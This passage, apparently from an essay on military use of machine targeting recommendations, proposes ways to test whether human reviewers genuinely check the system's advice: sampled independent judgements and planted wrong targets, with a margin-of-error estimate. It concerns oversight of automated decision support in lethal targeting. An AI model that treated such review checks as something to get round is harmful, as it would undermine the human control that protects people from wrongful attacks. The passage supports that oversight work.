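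To tell them apart, the force has to know which recommendations were wrong. It could ask reviewers to record their own judgement on a random sample of cases before they see the machine's, as the pathologists did. If that takes 20 minutes and the sample is 5%, it adds an average of one minute per case. This would also avoid the problem in the West Point figures, because the force could distinguish a reviewer who rejected good advice from one who had agreed with it all along.

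Alternatively, the force could plant recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. With fifty planted errors, a catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping. The force would need to run the test during busy periods, because the catch rate on a quiet afternoon is poor evidence of the rate on a night with a thousand nominations. It would also need a reliable way to remove every approved planted target from the list before the list reached anyone who could carry out an attack.
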